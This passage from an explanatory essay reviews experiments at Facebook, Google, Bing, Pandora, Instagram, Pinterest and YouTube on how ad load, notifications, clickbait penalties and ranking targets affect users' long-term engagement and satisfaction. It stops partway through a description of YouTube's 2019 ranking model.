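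The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it provides weaker evidence about people who had stopped using it. If ads had driven away the users who disliked them most, those who stayed would value Facebook more than average, and comparing users with and without ads would understate the harm. People without ads also have friends who see ads. If ads make those friends post less, Facebook becomes duller for both groups, and no comparison between them can show this effect. Goodman and colleagues quote an internal Meta document that acknowledges this second problem.

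Four of the seven researchers on the Brynjolfsson study worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The researchers point out that they compared normal advertising with almost none. Their result therefore can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ad load.

### A search engine that lost searches by demoting ads

In one experiment, users seemed to prefer more prominent ads. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analyzed a 56-day test from 2017 on a widely used American search engine, with 3.3 million users. Half saw the usual results. For the other half, the search engine raised the score an ad needed to appear in the main column, and most ads that fell short moved to the side of the page. This reduced the average number of ads in the main column by 17%, from 1.00 per page to 0.83. The total number of ads hardly changed, so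 the experiment tested the position of ads more than their quantity.

Over about three months, users shown the usual ads searched 2.47% more than users shown less prominent ones. That figure depends heavily on a few extremely active accounts, and without the top 0.05% of users the increase was 0.55%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the more prominent ads didn't drive users away than that they attracted any. Sahni and Zhang estimate that these ads raised revenue by between 4.3% and 14.6%, depending on what advertisers paid per click.

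More searching can be a bad sign, because people search again when they don't find what they need. Sahni and Zhang give several reasons to reject that explanation:

- The difference in use continued after the experiment ended and both groups saw the same kind of page.
- Users with the prominent ads also began more separate search sessions, whereas repeated failed searches would mostly lengthen existing ones.
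- Among about 51,000 people who had earlier used the site to look for a rival search engine, prominent ads raised searching by about 2.5%. These people could easily have left if the ads had bothered them.

The researchers explain this by arguing that ads filled a gap in the ordinary search results. Search engines judge a website partly by how many other sites link to it, so a good new site can take a long time to rise in the rankings. Its owner can buy an ad immediately, though. The newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent.

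Sahni and Zhang inferred users' preference from their behavior in this experiment, assuming that people use a product more when they like it more. They didn't ask users how satisfied they were, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that users with more ads expressed higher satisfaction. The sample also contained relatively few of the search engine's regular users, who may be more tired of its ads. Sahni says the findings don't mean all search ads are good (Kinni 2024, *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, an article from Stanford's business school).

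### Why the results differ

Ad relevance explains more of the pattern than any other factor. When Google added less relevant ads, its users learned to ignore ads. The search engine in Sahni and Zhang's study demoted ads that had already passed a quality test, so people saw ordinary results instead, which were often less useful. The Facebook extension shows the effect of relevance most directly, because it changed which ads people saw without changing how many.

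Users' response to ads may depend on how much the ads interrupt them. People can skim past a text ad on a search page or scroll past one in a feed, so the easiest response to a bad ad is to ignore it. Radio listeners have to wait until the ad is over, which is why Sahni and Zhang warn against applying their results to radio and television. This difference would explain why Google users clicked less but kept searching, while Pandora listeners listened less. No experiment has compared more and less intrusive ads across these services while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

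Users also react more when they have an alternative. More Pandora listeners paid to remove ads when the ad load rose. Price (2018), in *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads*, reports that older listeners were as likely to pay as to quit the service. Pandora keeps the listeners who pay, even though its advertisers can no longer reach them, so a high ad load is less costly to Pandora than the fall in free listening suggests.

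Facebook has no such obvious substitute. When Goodman and colleagues paid people to use it less, 39% of the time they saved went to activities away from their phones and only 6% to Instagram and Snapchat. The rest was spread over games, web browsing, YouTube and many other apps. People evidently had other things to do, and they cut their Facebook use by more than half when paid. Ads were too small a nuisance to have a similar effect. In search, where switching is easy, the people most aware of a rival responded most favorably to the prominent ads. An easy alternative seems to strengthen users' reactions to both good and bad ads, and to turn users against ads only when the ads are bad.

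Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Google's main finding was about clicks per ad, while the Facebook experiments measured time spent on the site and the dollar value users placed on it. A person who has learned to ignore every ad on Facebook may spend as long there as before, and value it just as much, while earning Meta less. Low elasticities of time spent can therefore coexist with strong ad blindness. Goodman and colleagues cite Meta as recognizing that people with a higher ad load are less likely to click on ads.

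### How far users' reactions limit ad load

Users' reactions probably limit ads most on audio services, where ads are hard to avoid and people listen less when they hear more of them. But a company has to know about this reaction to respond to it, and a month-long test at Pandora would have revealed only a third of the effect. A manager who relied on such tests would tend to run too many ads, and would have to wait more than a year to see the full loss of listening.

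In search, the limit on ad load depends on the quality of the next ad. Google had reason to halve the ad load on its mobile search pages because its users were learning to ignore ads. The search engine that Sahni and Zhang studied had no such reason, since demoting ads reduced its revenue and apparently the number of searches. Self-interest can lead a search engine to remove bad ads, but it gives no general reason to show fewer ads overall.

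The number of ads affects use least on social networks. If time on Facebook keeps falling at a constant rate as the number of ads rises, doubling the ad load would reduce time by about 9%, and users would still see about 82% more ads in total. Goodman and colleagues calculate that if this lost time were the only drawback of showing more ads on Facebook and Instagram, the most profitable ad load would be 7 to 10 times the current one.

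Something else must therefore hold the number of ads down, and Goodman and colleagues propose several causes. Additional ads are less relevant and bring in less money each. Users become less likely to click. A person who uses Facebook less also gives friends less reason to visit, so the total loss of time may exceed what an experiment on separate individuals detects. A test that tracks only each person's own minutes would miss the last two causes, which are reactions by users.

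Facebook appears to account for differences among users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that ads made up 12.8% of the average user's feed, but the share was almost two percentage points lower for people their model predicted to be more sensitive to ads. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Facebook showing fewer ads to the people most likely to leave and more to everyone else, even if they would prefer fewer.

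More competition would not necessarily reduce the number of ads. Katz and Allcott (2025), in *Digital Media Mergers*, simulated separating Facebook from Instagram and found that ad loads would rise, benefiting advertisers and hurting users. Goodman and colleagues' model suggests one way this could happen. A company that owns both services has a reason to limit ads on one of them, because scarcity keeps up the price of ads on the other. Separate owners would lose that reason, and users of these services react too weakly to additional ads to deter the owners from showing more.

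## Notifications, clickbait and poor search results

Notifications, misleading headlines and even bad search results can raise activity for a few weeks but lower it over months or years. Sigerson and colleagues report that people who run experiments at large platforms consider such reversals rare. The known cases still show how they happen.

Microsoft's search experiments are better documented than the experiments at Facebook, YouTube and Pinterest. Microsoft described its designs and results, with figures, in conference papers. Most of what outsiders know about the other companies' experiments comes from blog posts by the companies or their engineers, a leaked document and two books. These sources usually give one or two numbers, which no one outside the companies can check.

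### Fewer notifications on Facebook

Sending a phone notification, such as an alert about a friend's new photo, costs almost nothing, and some recipients will open the app. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists separate predictions of how likely a person is to want a notification and how likely they are to open the app after receiving it. The two can differ because people may open the app out of curiosity about a vague alert and then be disappointed.

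In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. At first, these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team for this result. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the early loss and later gain were, or when these users began spending more time than the control group.

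In *Push Notifications*, the engineer Eugene Yan describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. People who get irrelevant notifications may start to ignore them, turn them off or delete the app. Ignoring notifications resembles ad blindness, and people could stop ignoring them if the notifications improved. Turning them off is harder to undo, because the company can no longer send that person even the notifications they would want.

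An invented example shows how an early loss can become a gain. Suppose an app sends each user five notifications a day, and each has a 10% chance of causing a visit, for an average of 0.5 visits a day. The company then sends a test group only the best two, each with a 15% chance, for an average of 0.3 visits. In a two-week test, the change would look like a clear mistake. But after a year, half of the people who kept getting five notifications have turned them off, and the others respond to only 6% of them, so the average is now 0.5 × 5 × 0.06 = 0.15 visits a day. In the test group, a tenth of the people have turned notifications off and the rest respond as before, so the average is 0.9 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.27 visits a day.

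Time spent doesn't directly measure user value, as the man who opens an app forty times a day illustrates. Still, Facebook's result is better evidence than most that a change helped users. Users spent more time on the product while it interrupted them less, so more of that time was probably their own choice.

### Pinterest's badges

An experiment at Pinterest, a service for collecting and sharing images, had a different result. It tested badges, the small numbers on an app's icon that signal something new. According to Sigerson and colleagues, badges soon raised daily active users by 7%, but the gain shrank to 2.5% over the experiment, which ran for more than a year. A manager who relied on the early figure would have made the right decision but overestimated the lasting gain almost threefold.

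In a blog post, a Pinterest engineer sorted users by how active they were and found that notification badges on the app icon turned some people who would otherwise have been marginal or dormant into casual or core users. The engineer concluded that badges improve long-term retention. *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024), an article on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, quotes a passage from the post.

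The Facebook and Pinterest results are compatible because Pinterest compared badges with no badges, while Facebook compared many notifications with fewer. One reminder may bring back a person who had forgotten about an app, but by the tenth reminder of the day that person mostly learns to ignore them. Badges also don't interrupt people, since they appear silently on the app's icon. Neither company tested these explanations against each other, though.

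### Notifications that cause a visit

Instagram found a way to send fewer notifications without even a temporary loss. It sends some users a daily digest of new stories (short-lived photos and videos) from accounts they follow. It used to choose recipients by predicting who would click on the digest. As Meta explained in a 2022 engineering post, this sent a large portion of the digests to people who were already very active. Many of them would have opened Instagram and seen the same stories anyway.

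The new method predicts how much a notification changes the chance that a person will be active:

u = Pr(active if Instagram sends the notification) − Pr(active if it doesn't)

These invented figures for two users show how the two methods differ.

| User | Chance of clicking | Active if sent | Active if not sent | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Instagram daily | 30% | 96% | 95% | 1 point |
| Opens Instagram now and then | 10% | 28% | 20% | 8 points |

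A system that predicts clicks would notify the daily user first, although the notification hardly affects whether that person visits. Ranking people by u instead would put the occasional user first.

No one can observe how the same person would act both with and without the same notification, so Instagram estimated u from an experiment. It randomly dropped half of the digests it was about to send and compared the outcomes. It then trained a neural network on the results to predict u for each user, and sent digests only where the prediction was high enough. Meta reports that it sent substantially fewer digests than under the old method and saw no decline in engagement, but it doesn't say how many fewer or how long the test lasted.

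Instagram's old method counted real clicks, but it credited notifications with visits that would have happened without them. This error was visible in the short run, so Instagram didn't need a year-long holdout to find it, and correcting it did not reduce engagement. Of all the experiments in this area, this is the easiest case for the self-correction argument.

However, the method can miss long-term harm from frequent notifications. Instagram randomized each digest separately, so users in the experiment kept receiving some digests and missing others. If frequent digests gradually led people to ignore all notifications, activity would fall whether or not Instagram sent the next one, and u would not reflect the decline. Facebook's experiment could detect it because the same people received fewer notifications all year. Nor does u measure whether people were glad they visited. The method favors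 notifying people whose visits depend most on being prompted, which may include people trying to use Instagram less.

Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that lowers the score of repetitive notifications, such as several about the same author or the same kind of content. Meta says that this significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people click. The higher click rate is weak evidence of a long-term benefit, because dropping the notifications people are least likely to click raises the rate even if no one's behavior changes.

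Publishing such results did not lead to a general reduction in notifications. The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), a newsletter item based on Wall Street Journal data, reports that nearly every major social media app sent more notifications in January 2024 than in July 2023, with the largest increase at Instagram. This shows that apps can know about notification fatigue and still send more. However, the figures count notifications, not their relevance, so they don't prove that the apps ignored the earlier results.

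### Clickbait and ad farms on Facebook

Posts in a feed can have the same delayed effect as notifications. Clickbait and links to ad farms are two well-known kinds of Facebook post that attract clicks and then disappoint. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) defines clickbait headlines as those that either withhold information readers need to understand what the article is about or exaggerate the article to create misleading expectations. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates if the article only warns against eating too many. Facebook's staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by these criteria, and a system then identified phrases common in clickbait. Facebook also began to show fewer links to ad farms, which Fortune (2017) described as web pages with little substance and many disruptive, shocking or malicious ads.

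The quality terms in Facebook's ranking formula penalize such posts, which often works against engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that many workshop participants had found negative correlations between quality scores and predicted engagement, especially for posts shared through long chains of reposts. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

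Facebook measured the penalties' effect in an experiment it called the "minimal integrity holdout". A random group of users got a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula, and removing the terms for clickbait and ad farms had the biggest impact. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures; for instance, they saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active.

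Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figures from a leaked internal document from 2019 and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't say how large the later decline was. The experiment removed several quality terms at once, so terms other than the two most important ones might have contributed to the decline.

A rise of 0.4% is small, but teams at very large platforms look for gains of that size. If a team had tested removing the penalties for a month, the results would have supported a launch. The later decline probably occurred because each disappointing click slightly lowers what a person expects from the next post. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggested the same explanation for why their Facebook users took weeks to react to irrelevant ads.

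The holdout probably understates the harm to Facebook from dropping the penalties for everyone. Only a small group of users saw the unpenalized feed, so publishers had no reason to change what they posted. Without penalties, clickbait would reach far more people, publishers would earn more from it, and they would presumably produce more. An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds cannot measure that increase in production.

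Facebook introduced the penalties before it had any such long-run evidence. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) says the company reduced clickbait and pages full of disruptive ads because people had told it they disliked them. If that account is right, complaints prompted the correction, and the holdout later confirmed that it was also good for the business. This route is faster than the one in the self-correction argument, but it depends on users knowing what annoys them and on the company listening to them before its metrics show a reason to.

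Long holdouts also keep some users on the worse version. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg Businessweek report of one case. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to keep feeds from narrowing to one kind of content. It withheld the change from about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people, to measure how much the safeguard reduced daily active users. One of them was a 16-year-old whose account the company reviewed in March 2023. The review recommended shrinking the group to less than 1% of users. A smaller group exposes fewer people to a possible harm but makes a small change in retention harder to detect.

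### Tabloid-style videos on YouTube

YouTube had a similar experience with sensational videos, except that it started by penalizing them and saw the loss first. In 2015 it noticed these videos on users' homepages and began demoting them. Cunningham and colleagues report that after three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5%. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group without the demotion. Their source is a book by the investor John Doerr, which quotes Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation system.

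Goodrow's 2021 account, published by YouTube, differs slightly. It reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no demotion, and doesn't mention an early loss. The two accounts could both be true if watch time was half a percent below the holdout in the third week and half a percent above it by the eleventh. If the 2021 figure is instead an average for the whole period, the gain at the end must have been larger than 0.5% to offset the early loss. Goodrow may also have misremembered a figure in one of the accounts, and since both come from the same person, neither confirms the other.

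In its 2021 post, YouTube was answering the charge that it profits from low-quality videos, and it argued that "Responsibility is good for business." A company has more reason to publish an experiment that supports this message than one in which demoting popular videos permanently reduced watch time.

The mechanism is probably the same as on Facebook, except that a sensational title often keeps people watching for a while, so the video scores well on watch time as well as clicks. YouTube had already started ranking videos partly by watch time before the experiment, so that change alone had not solved the problem.

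YouTube would have dropped the demotion if it had relied on a three-week result. Its managers either expected the loss to be temporary or thought the demotion was worth the loss. It is unclear from the accounts which explanation is true, but only the first would be an example of commercial self-interest.

### A bug that made Bing more money

During an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug caused some users to see very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that these users each made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and in the short run the bug appeared to advance both.

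People who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads hadn't changed and were now more useful relative to the worse results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

However, the later loss from the bug itself is an inference, because Kohavi and colleagues don't report that revenue from these users eventually fell. They considered it obvious that the gains were temporary, and no company would leave such a bug in place for a year to measure the loss.

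Something similar happened at Facebook in February 2018, when a researcher all but turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which draws on a leaked internal report, these users had a worse experience and Facebook made more money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2018 report on what may be the same test, in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The extra revenue therefore might not have lasted.

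The mistake lasted longer at Amazon. Greg Linden (2012), a former employee, recalled in a comment on the Bing paper that pop-up ads won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. Amazon kept the ads up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue, and then removed them. This is the full sequence that the self-correction argument describes, and it shows that correction can take months even at a company that experiments a lot. However, the only evidence is Linden's recollection, which includes no figures.

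### Making search results worse on purpose

A second Bing experiment comes closer to showing what happens later. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes how Microsoft deliberately gave some users worse results for 47 days between January and March 2011. The paper doesn't name the search engine, but Sigerson and colleagues identify it as Bing. About half of the 2.2 million American users in the experiment got the normal results, and the rest got results from an older ranking system that scored about 3 points lower on a standard measure of relevance.

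When people searched for "yahoo email", the normal group saw the login page first, while the other group's top results were Yahoo's homepage, a how-to article and a Wikipedia page. Most cases were less drastic. Almost every query had at least one changed result in the top ten, but the first three, which people mostly look at, often stayed the same.

The researchers separately tracked unique queries per session and sessions per user, which a simple count of searches would combine. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day, as people rephrased failed searches. Sessions per user also rose for three days, then declined gradually, and after almost two weeks the group with worse results was clearly behind.

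The rise in sessions during the first three days was not statistically significant and may have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues warn that results from the first few days of an experiment swing widely and then settle, which often looks like a trend where there is none. The rise in queries was much too large to be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that when results get worse, people search more at first and return less often later, but weak evidence that they return more often at first.

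For most people the overall effect was small. Users with worse results were active on 0.3% fewer days, and they were no more likely to abandon the search engine during the experiment. Song and colleagues then looked for a stronger effect among people who had encountered very bad results. Using human ratings, they picked out about 450 queries for which the first three results had become much worse. They selected users who first made one of these queries after the third week, 5,134 in the group with worse results and 5,287 in the normal group.

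Before encountering a bad query, the two sets of users behaved alike. Afterwards, the following happened to those with worse results:

- The number of sessions per user fell by about 5% within days and at times by as much as 20%, compared with the normal group.
- The number of unique queries per user rose for six or seven days and then dropped below the normal group's.
- The share of queries that simply named a website, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% to as much as 64%.

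The last change suggests that people had lost trust in the search engine and now used it mainly for easy tasks. They probably took harder questions elsewhere, although Microsoft could not observe this.

It also shows how a metric can recover while the product stays bad. The share of queries on which people clicked a result fell during the first week, then climbed back to about the normal group's level even though the results hadn't improved. People had stopped asking difficult questions, so more of the remaining searches were for the names of websites, and almost everyone who types in a website's name clicks the first result. An analyst who watched only the click rate would have concluded that users no longer minded the poor results.

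Song and colleagues also tried to predict from three weeks of records whether a person would have more or fewer search sessions the following week. Predictions based only on the number of past sessions were about as accurate as a coin toss. A model that also used clicks, session length and the number of queries without a click was right 72% of the time. The data therefore contained signs of dissatisfaction before people started to come back less.

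The experiment is limited evidence of a reversal in profits, because Song and colleagues don't report revenue and 47 days is short compared with Facebook's two years. The two Bing studies complement each other, since the bug raised revenue at first and the deliberate experiment showed people using Bing less over time. But no published study has followed the same group of Bing users from the gain in revenue to the loss.

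### Sessions per user

Microsoft used the lesson of the bug to choose a better metric. Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment can't measure the effect on the number of users, because its design determines how many people are in each group. Fewer queries per session can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up, so Bing should reduce this number only as long as people still complete their tasks. That leaves sessions per user, which the researchers call the key metric to increase, because satisfied people come back more often. They would have preferred to count tasks, as Google did in its ad experiments, but had no good way to identify a task.

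In the following invented example, a search engine makes its results worse and keeps them that way.

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10.0 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| First month after | 10.0 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| A year after | 8.5 | 2.25 | 19.1 |

Total queries rise by 12.5% in the first month, although users are no better off. Sessions per user don't rise, so a company judging the change by that metric would see no reason to launch it. Sahni and Zhang relied on the same distinction in their test of search ads.

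Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, a later textbook chapter, that Bing still uses revenue as a criterion but weighs it against sessions per user and several other measures of users' experience. They write that using revenue alone could lead a company to plaster its site with ads.

The new metric is harder to use than the old ones. Usually, a longer experiment gives a more precise result, because more people visit the site and enter the test. The uncertainty in a percentage change is roughly proportional to

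(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

For sessions per user, the numerator of this fraction grows too. After one day almost everyone has had one or two sessions, but after a month some people have had sixty and others only one. Kohavi and colleagues found that over 31 days the two effects nearly canceled out, so running a test longer hardly made the estimate more precise. The remedy is to include more users from the start. A company that runs thousands of tests at once can't give each of them millions of users, so many small losses in sessions will go unnoticed.

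A problem with Bing's testing system revealed that such losses can last for months. Bing used the same groups of users for one experiment after another, and some new experiments showed strange effects on metrics unrelated to the change because earlier experiments were still affecting users' behavior. In one case, a bug had given people a very bad experience, and three months after it ended they still had not fully returned to their previous behavior. As in the post-period of Google's ad experiments, the remaining difference must have come from what people had learned.

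A drop in sessions per user is a useful warning for Bing partly because dissatisfied searchers can switch to Google in seconds. The metric would be less sensitive to dissatisfaction on a service that people can't easily leave.

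## YouTube's change from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed the main target of its recommendations twice. It ranked videos largely by clicks until 2012 and then by watch time, and since 2017 it has also predicted how viewers would rate each video in a survey. It made both changes after its engineers concluded that a video could do well on the existing target and still disappoint its viewers.

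### Clicks

In early 2011 Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), based on an interview with him, the team used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views surged.

The engineers then noticed that viewers often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch with a title about a knockout, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, which might be just as misleading. Each attempt counted as a view, so the system recorded one failed search as several successes. Bing's bug had a similar effect, because people who couldn't find what they wanted searched more.

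In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time as the goal, according to the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube applied the change to suggested videos on March 15, 2012, and views fell by about 20% in one day. It later extended the change to search.

YouTube explained in 2012 that it now favored videos that increased a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on whatever the viewer watched next. A short clip that leads to three more videos can therefore rank above a long one after which people leave. Some creators had made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic would reliably work.

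Misleading videos lost views. Goodrow remembered a call from a man who had quit his job to make them and was now afraid he couldn't pay his mortgage.

### Whether viewers came back more often

The published evidence is weak for the popular claim that YouTube's retention rose when it stopped optimizing for clicks. The closest is Goodrow's recollection in the 2015 interview that just as many people were visiting the site after the change as before, and that watch time was increasing significantly. The steady number of visitors suggests that the change didn't drive people away, but it doesn't show that retention rose. YouTube also published no comparison with users who kept the old ranking, so outsiders can't tell how many people would have visited without the change.

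Even the early rise in watch time is open to some doubt. YouTube wrote in 2012 that viewing time across the site had increased immediately. But Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, a news report from the same year, says total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. After a 20% fall in views, the average view would have to be 25% longer to keep total watch time constant. The reported increase is only 17%, which would leave total watch time about 7% lower.

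This calculation combines figures from different sources and possibly different periods, so it doesn't prove YouTube wrong. Time on the site also includes time spent looking for something to watch, which could have fallen while viewing time rose.

YouTube told Business Insider that watch time had risen by 50% a year since 2012, and Marketing Dive reported 60% growth for the second quarter of 2015, which it attributed partly to the new ranking. But smartphones and faster connections spread during the same years, so the growth figures don't show how much the ranking contributed.

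YouTube also had a commercial reason to prefer watch time, since it can show more ads to people who watch for longer. In its 2012 post, it noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day. The company gave up a fifth of its views for a target more closely tied to its revenue. The change is a good example of self-interest, but the choice was an easy one because YouTube apparently didn't have to wait long for the benefit.

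### A billion hours a day

In the fall of 2012 YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* (Efrati) reports that this meant a tenfold increase, to about 20% of the time people spent watching television. Susan Wojcicki took over in 2014, when YouTube was a third of the way there. She later said the goal had given engineers "a North Star", according to a passage from Doerr's book quoted in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bergen, 2019).

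According to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of the book, the team made about 150 changes in 2016 that each raised watch time by around 0.2%. If those gains compounded, the total increase was about 35%. The team sometimes accepted a short-run loss of watch time in favor of another aim, but only after calculating how large the loss would be. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

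In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) announced the billion-hour milestone and said the hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos. By 2021 he was less sure that watch time and enjoyment were the same. In a post for YouTube that year, he admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

Watch time had exposed the fake fight videos because viewers left them within seconds, but it could not distinguish a video someone was glad to have watched from one they sat through and regretted. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company also said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Any such flaw mattered more as people relied more on recommendations. YouTube told Arab News that recommendations drove 40% of watch time in early 2014 and 70% by late 2017.

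### Staff warnings and YouTube's reply

Bergen's 2019 investigation for Bloomberg, which drew on interviews with more than 20 current and former employees, reported that YouTube's leaders had ignored years of internal warnings about false and inflammatory videos. Engadget's *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos* (2019) reports that many employees had proposed changes to the recommendations or tracked how popular these videos were to show managers the extent of the problem. According to The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement*, people said they were told "Don't rock the boat" when they raised concerns.

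A YouTube spokesperson replied that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform", according to MediaWell's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well*. In its 2021 post, YouTube said that people upload far more videos claiming the Earth is flat than videos saying it is round, but that the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average. The company also said it had seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, were more engaging on average than others.

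An average over all viewers is inconclusive because YouTube recommends different videos to different people. A conspiracy video that bores almost everyone can still get hours of watch time from the few who like it, and a system that maximizes watch time will recommend it to them. YouTube reports that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

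The employees' accounts are also limited because they reached the public through one news organization and don't show what executives knew about the effect of each proposal. The employees also weren't mainly describing disappointed viewers. Someone who enjoys a conspiracy video and comes back for more counts as satisfied under YouTube's measures.

### Valued watch time

YouTube began using survey answers to predict satisfaction in January 2017, three months after it reached the billion hours, though a spokeswoman later dated the shift toward satisfaction to 2016. Jim McFadden, an engineer who worked on recommendations, told Arab News that the idea came to him after he watched some particularly good videos, including a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. Nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he had liked the speech. He also worried that many people felt their nightly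 hours of comedy clips and sports highlights were a waste.

YouTube surveyed nearly 10% of its users. One version asked people to rate a video they had seen in the past week on a five-point scale, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The system reduced the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people use them with different intentions.

By 2021 YouTube was describing a survey that asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as *valued watch time* only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. It also asks viewers why they gave a high or low rating, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.

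The following invented example shows how YouTube's three targets can each favor a different video. It assumes that the system simply multiplies its predictions.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Expected minutes | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knockout" video without a fight | 20% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Compilation of random clips | 10% | 20 | 30% | 2.00 | 0.60 |
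| Language lesson | 8% | 12 | 85% | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The fake fight video gets the most clicks, the compilation the most watch time and the lesson the most valued watch time.

Most people never rate most videos, so YouTube trained a model on the survey ratings it has to predict the ratings other viewers would give. It checks the model by comparing predictions with ratings kept out of the training data. This can reveal errors in predictions for people who answer surveys, but not for people who never do.

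Ratings can mislead a ranking system in other ways:

- **Fans and opponents.** Loyal fans give glowing answers about their favorite stars, Bergen and Shaw report, and angry viewers sometimes organize to submit bad ones.
- **Falsehoods people enjoy.** Goodrow said in 2017 that he would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed down videos claiming the moon landing was a hoax, but that people report satisfaction with all sorts of things. YouTube's answer was a separate system in which human evaluators judge the accuracy of videos and train software to copy their decisions.
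- **Familiarity.** People tend to rate familiar things higher, so a system that predicts ratings keeps recommending channels they already know.

*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's remedy for this bias. The system divides each video's predicted rating by the average predicted rating of equally familiar videos. Suppose it predicts 4.5 stars for a video from a channel the viewer often watches and 4.2 for a video from a channel new to them. If the averages are 4.4 for the familiar group and 3.8 for the unfamiliar one, the adjusted scores are 1.02 and 1.11, so the video from the new channel ranks higher.

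The researchers report that viewers spent a larger share of their time on new content and that total watch time hardly changed. However, several confidence intervals in their main results table don't contain their own estimates, so the table must contain errors. The method also treats the higher ratings as a bias, but people return to a channel partly because they like it, so the division removes some real preference too.

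### The 2019 ranking system

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), a paper by YouTube engineers, is the most detailed public description of how YouTube combined engagement with satisfaction. It covers the list of suggestions beside a video and starts from the problem that clicks and viewing don't match a video's real usefulness, while asking people directly about every video is too expensive.

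The system works in four steps:

1. Several algorithms pick a few hundred candidates out of billions of videos. One looks for videos on the same topic as the current one, and another for videos that people often watch together with it.
2. For each candidate, a neural network takes in information about the video, the viewer and the situation, such as the time of day and the device.
3. The network predicts two kinds of behavior. The engagement predictions cover clicks and time spent watching. The satisfaction predictions cover likes, dismissals and survey ratings.
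4. A formula multiplies the predictions together, with a weight for each, and the system sorts the candidates by the result.

The third step is difficult because one network has to learn tasks that sometimes conflict. What helps it predict a click, such as a lurid thumbnail, may be of little use for predicting a rating. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the network several smaller parts called experts. For each task, a "gate" decides how much to rely on each expert:

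f = g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + gₙfₙ

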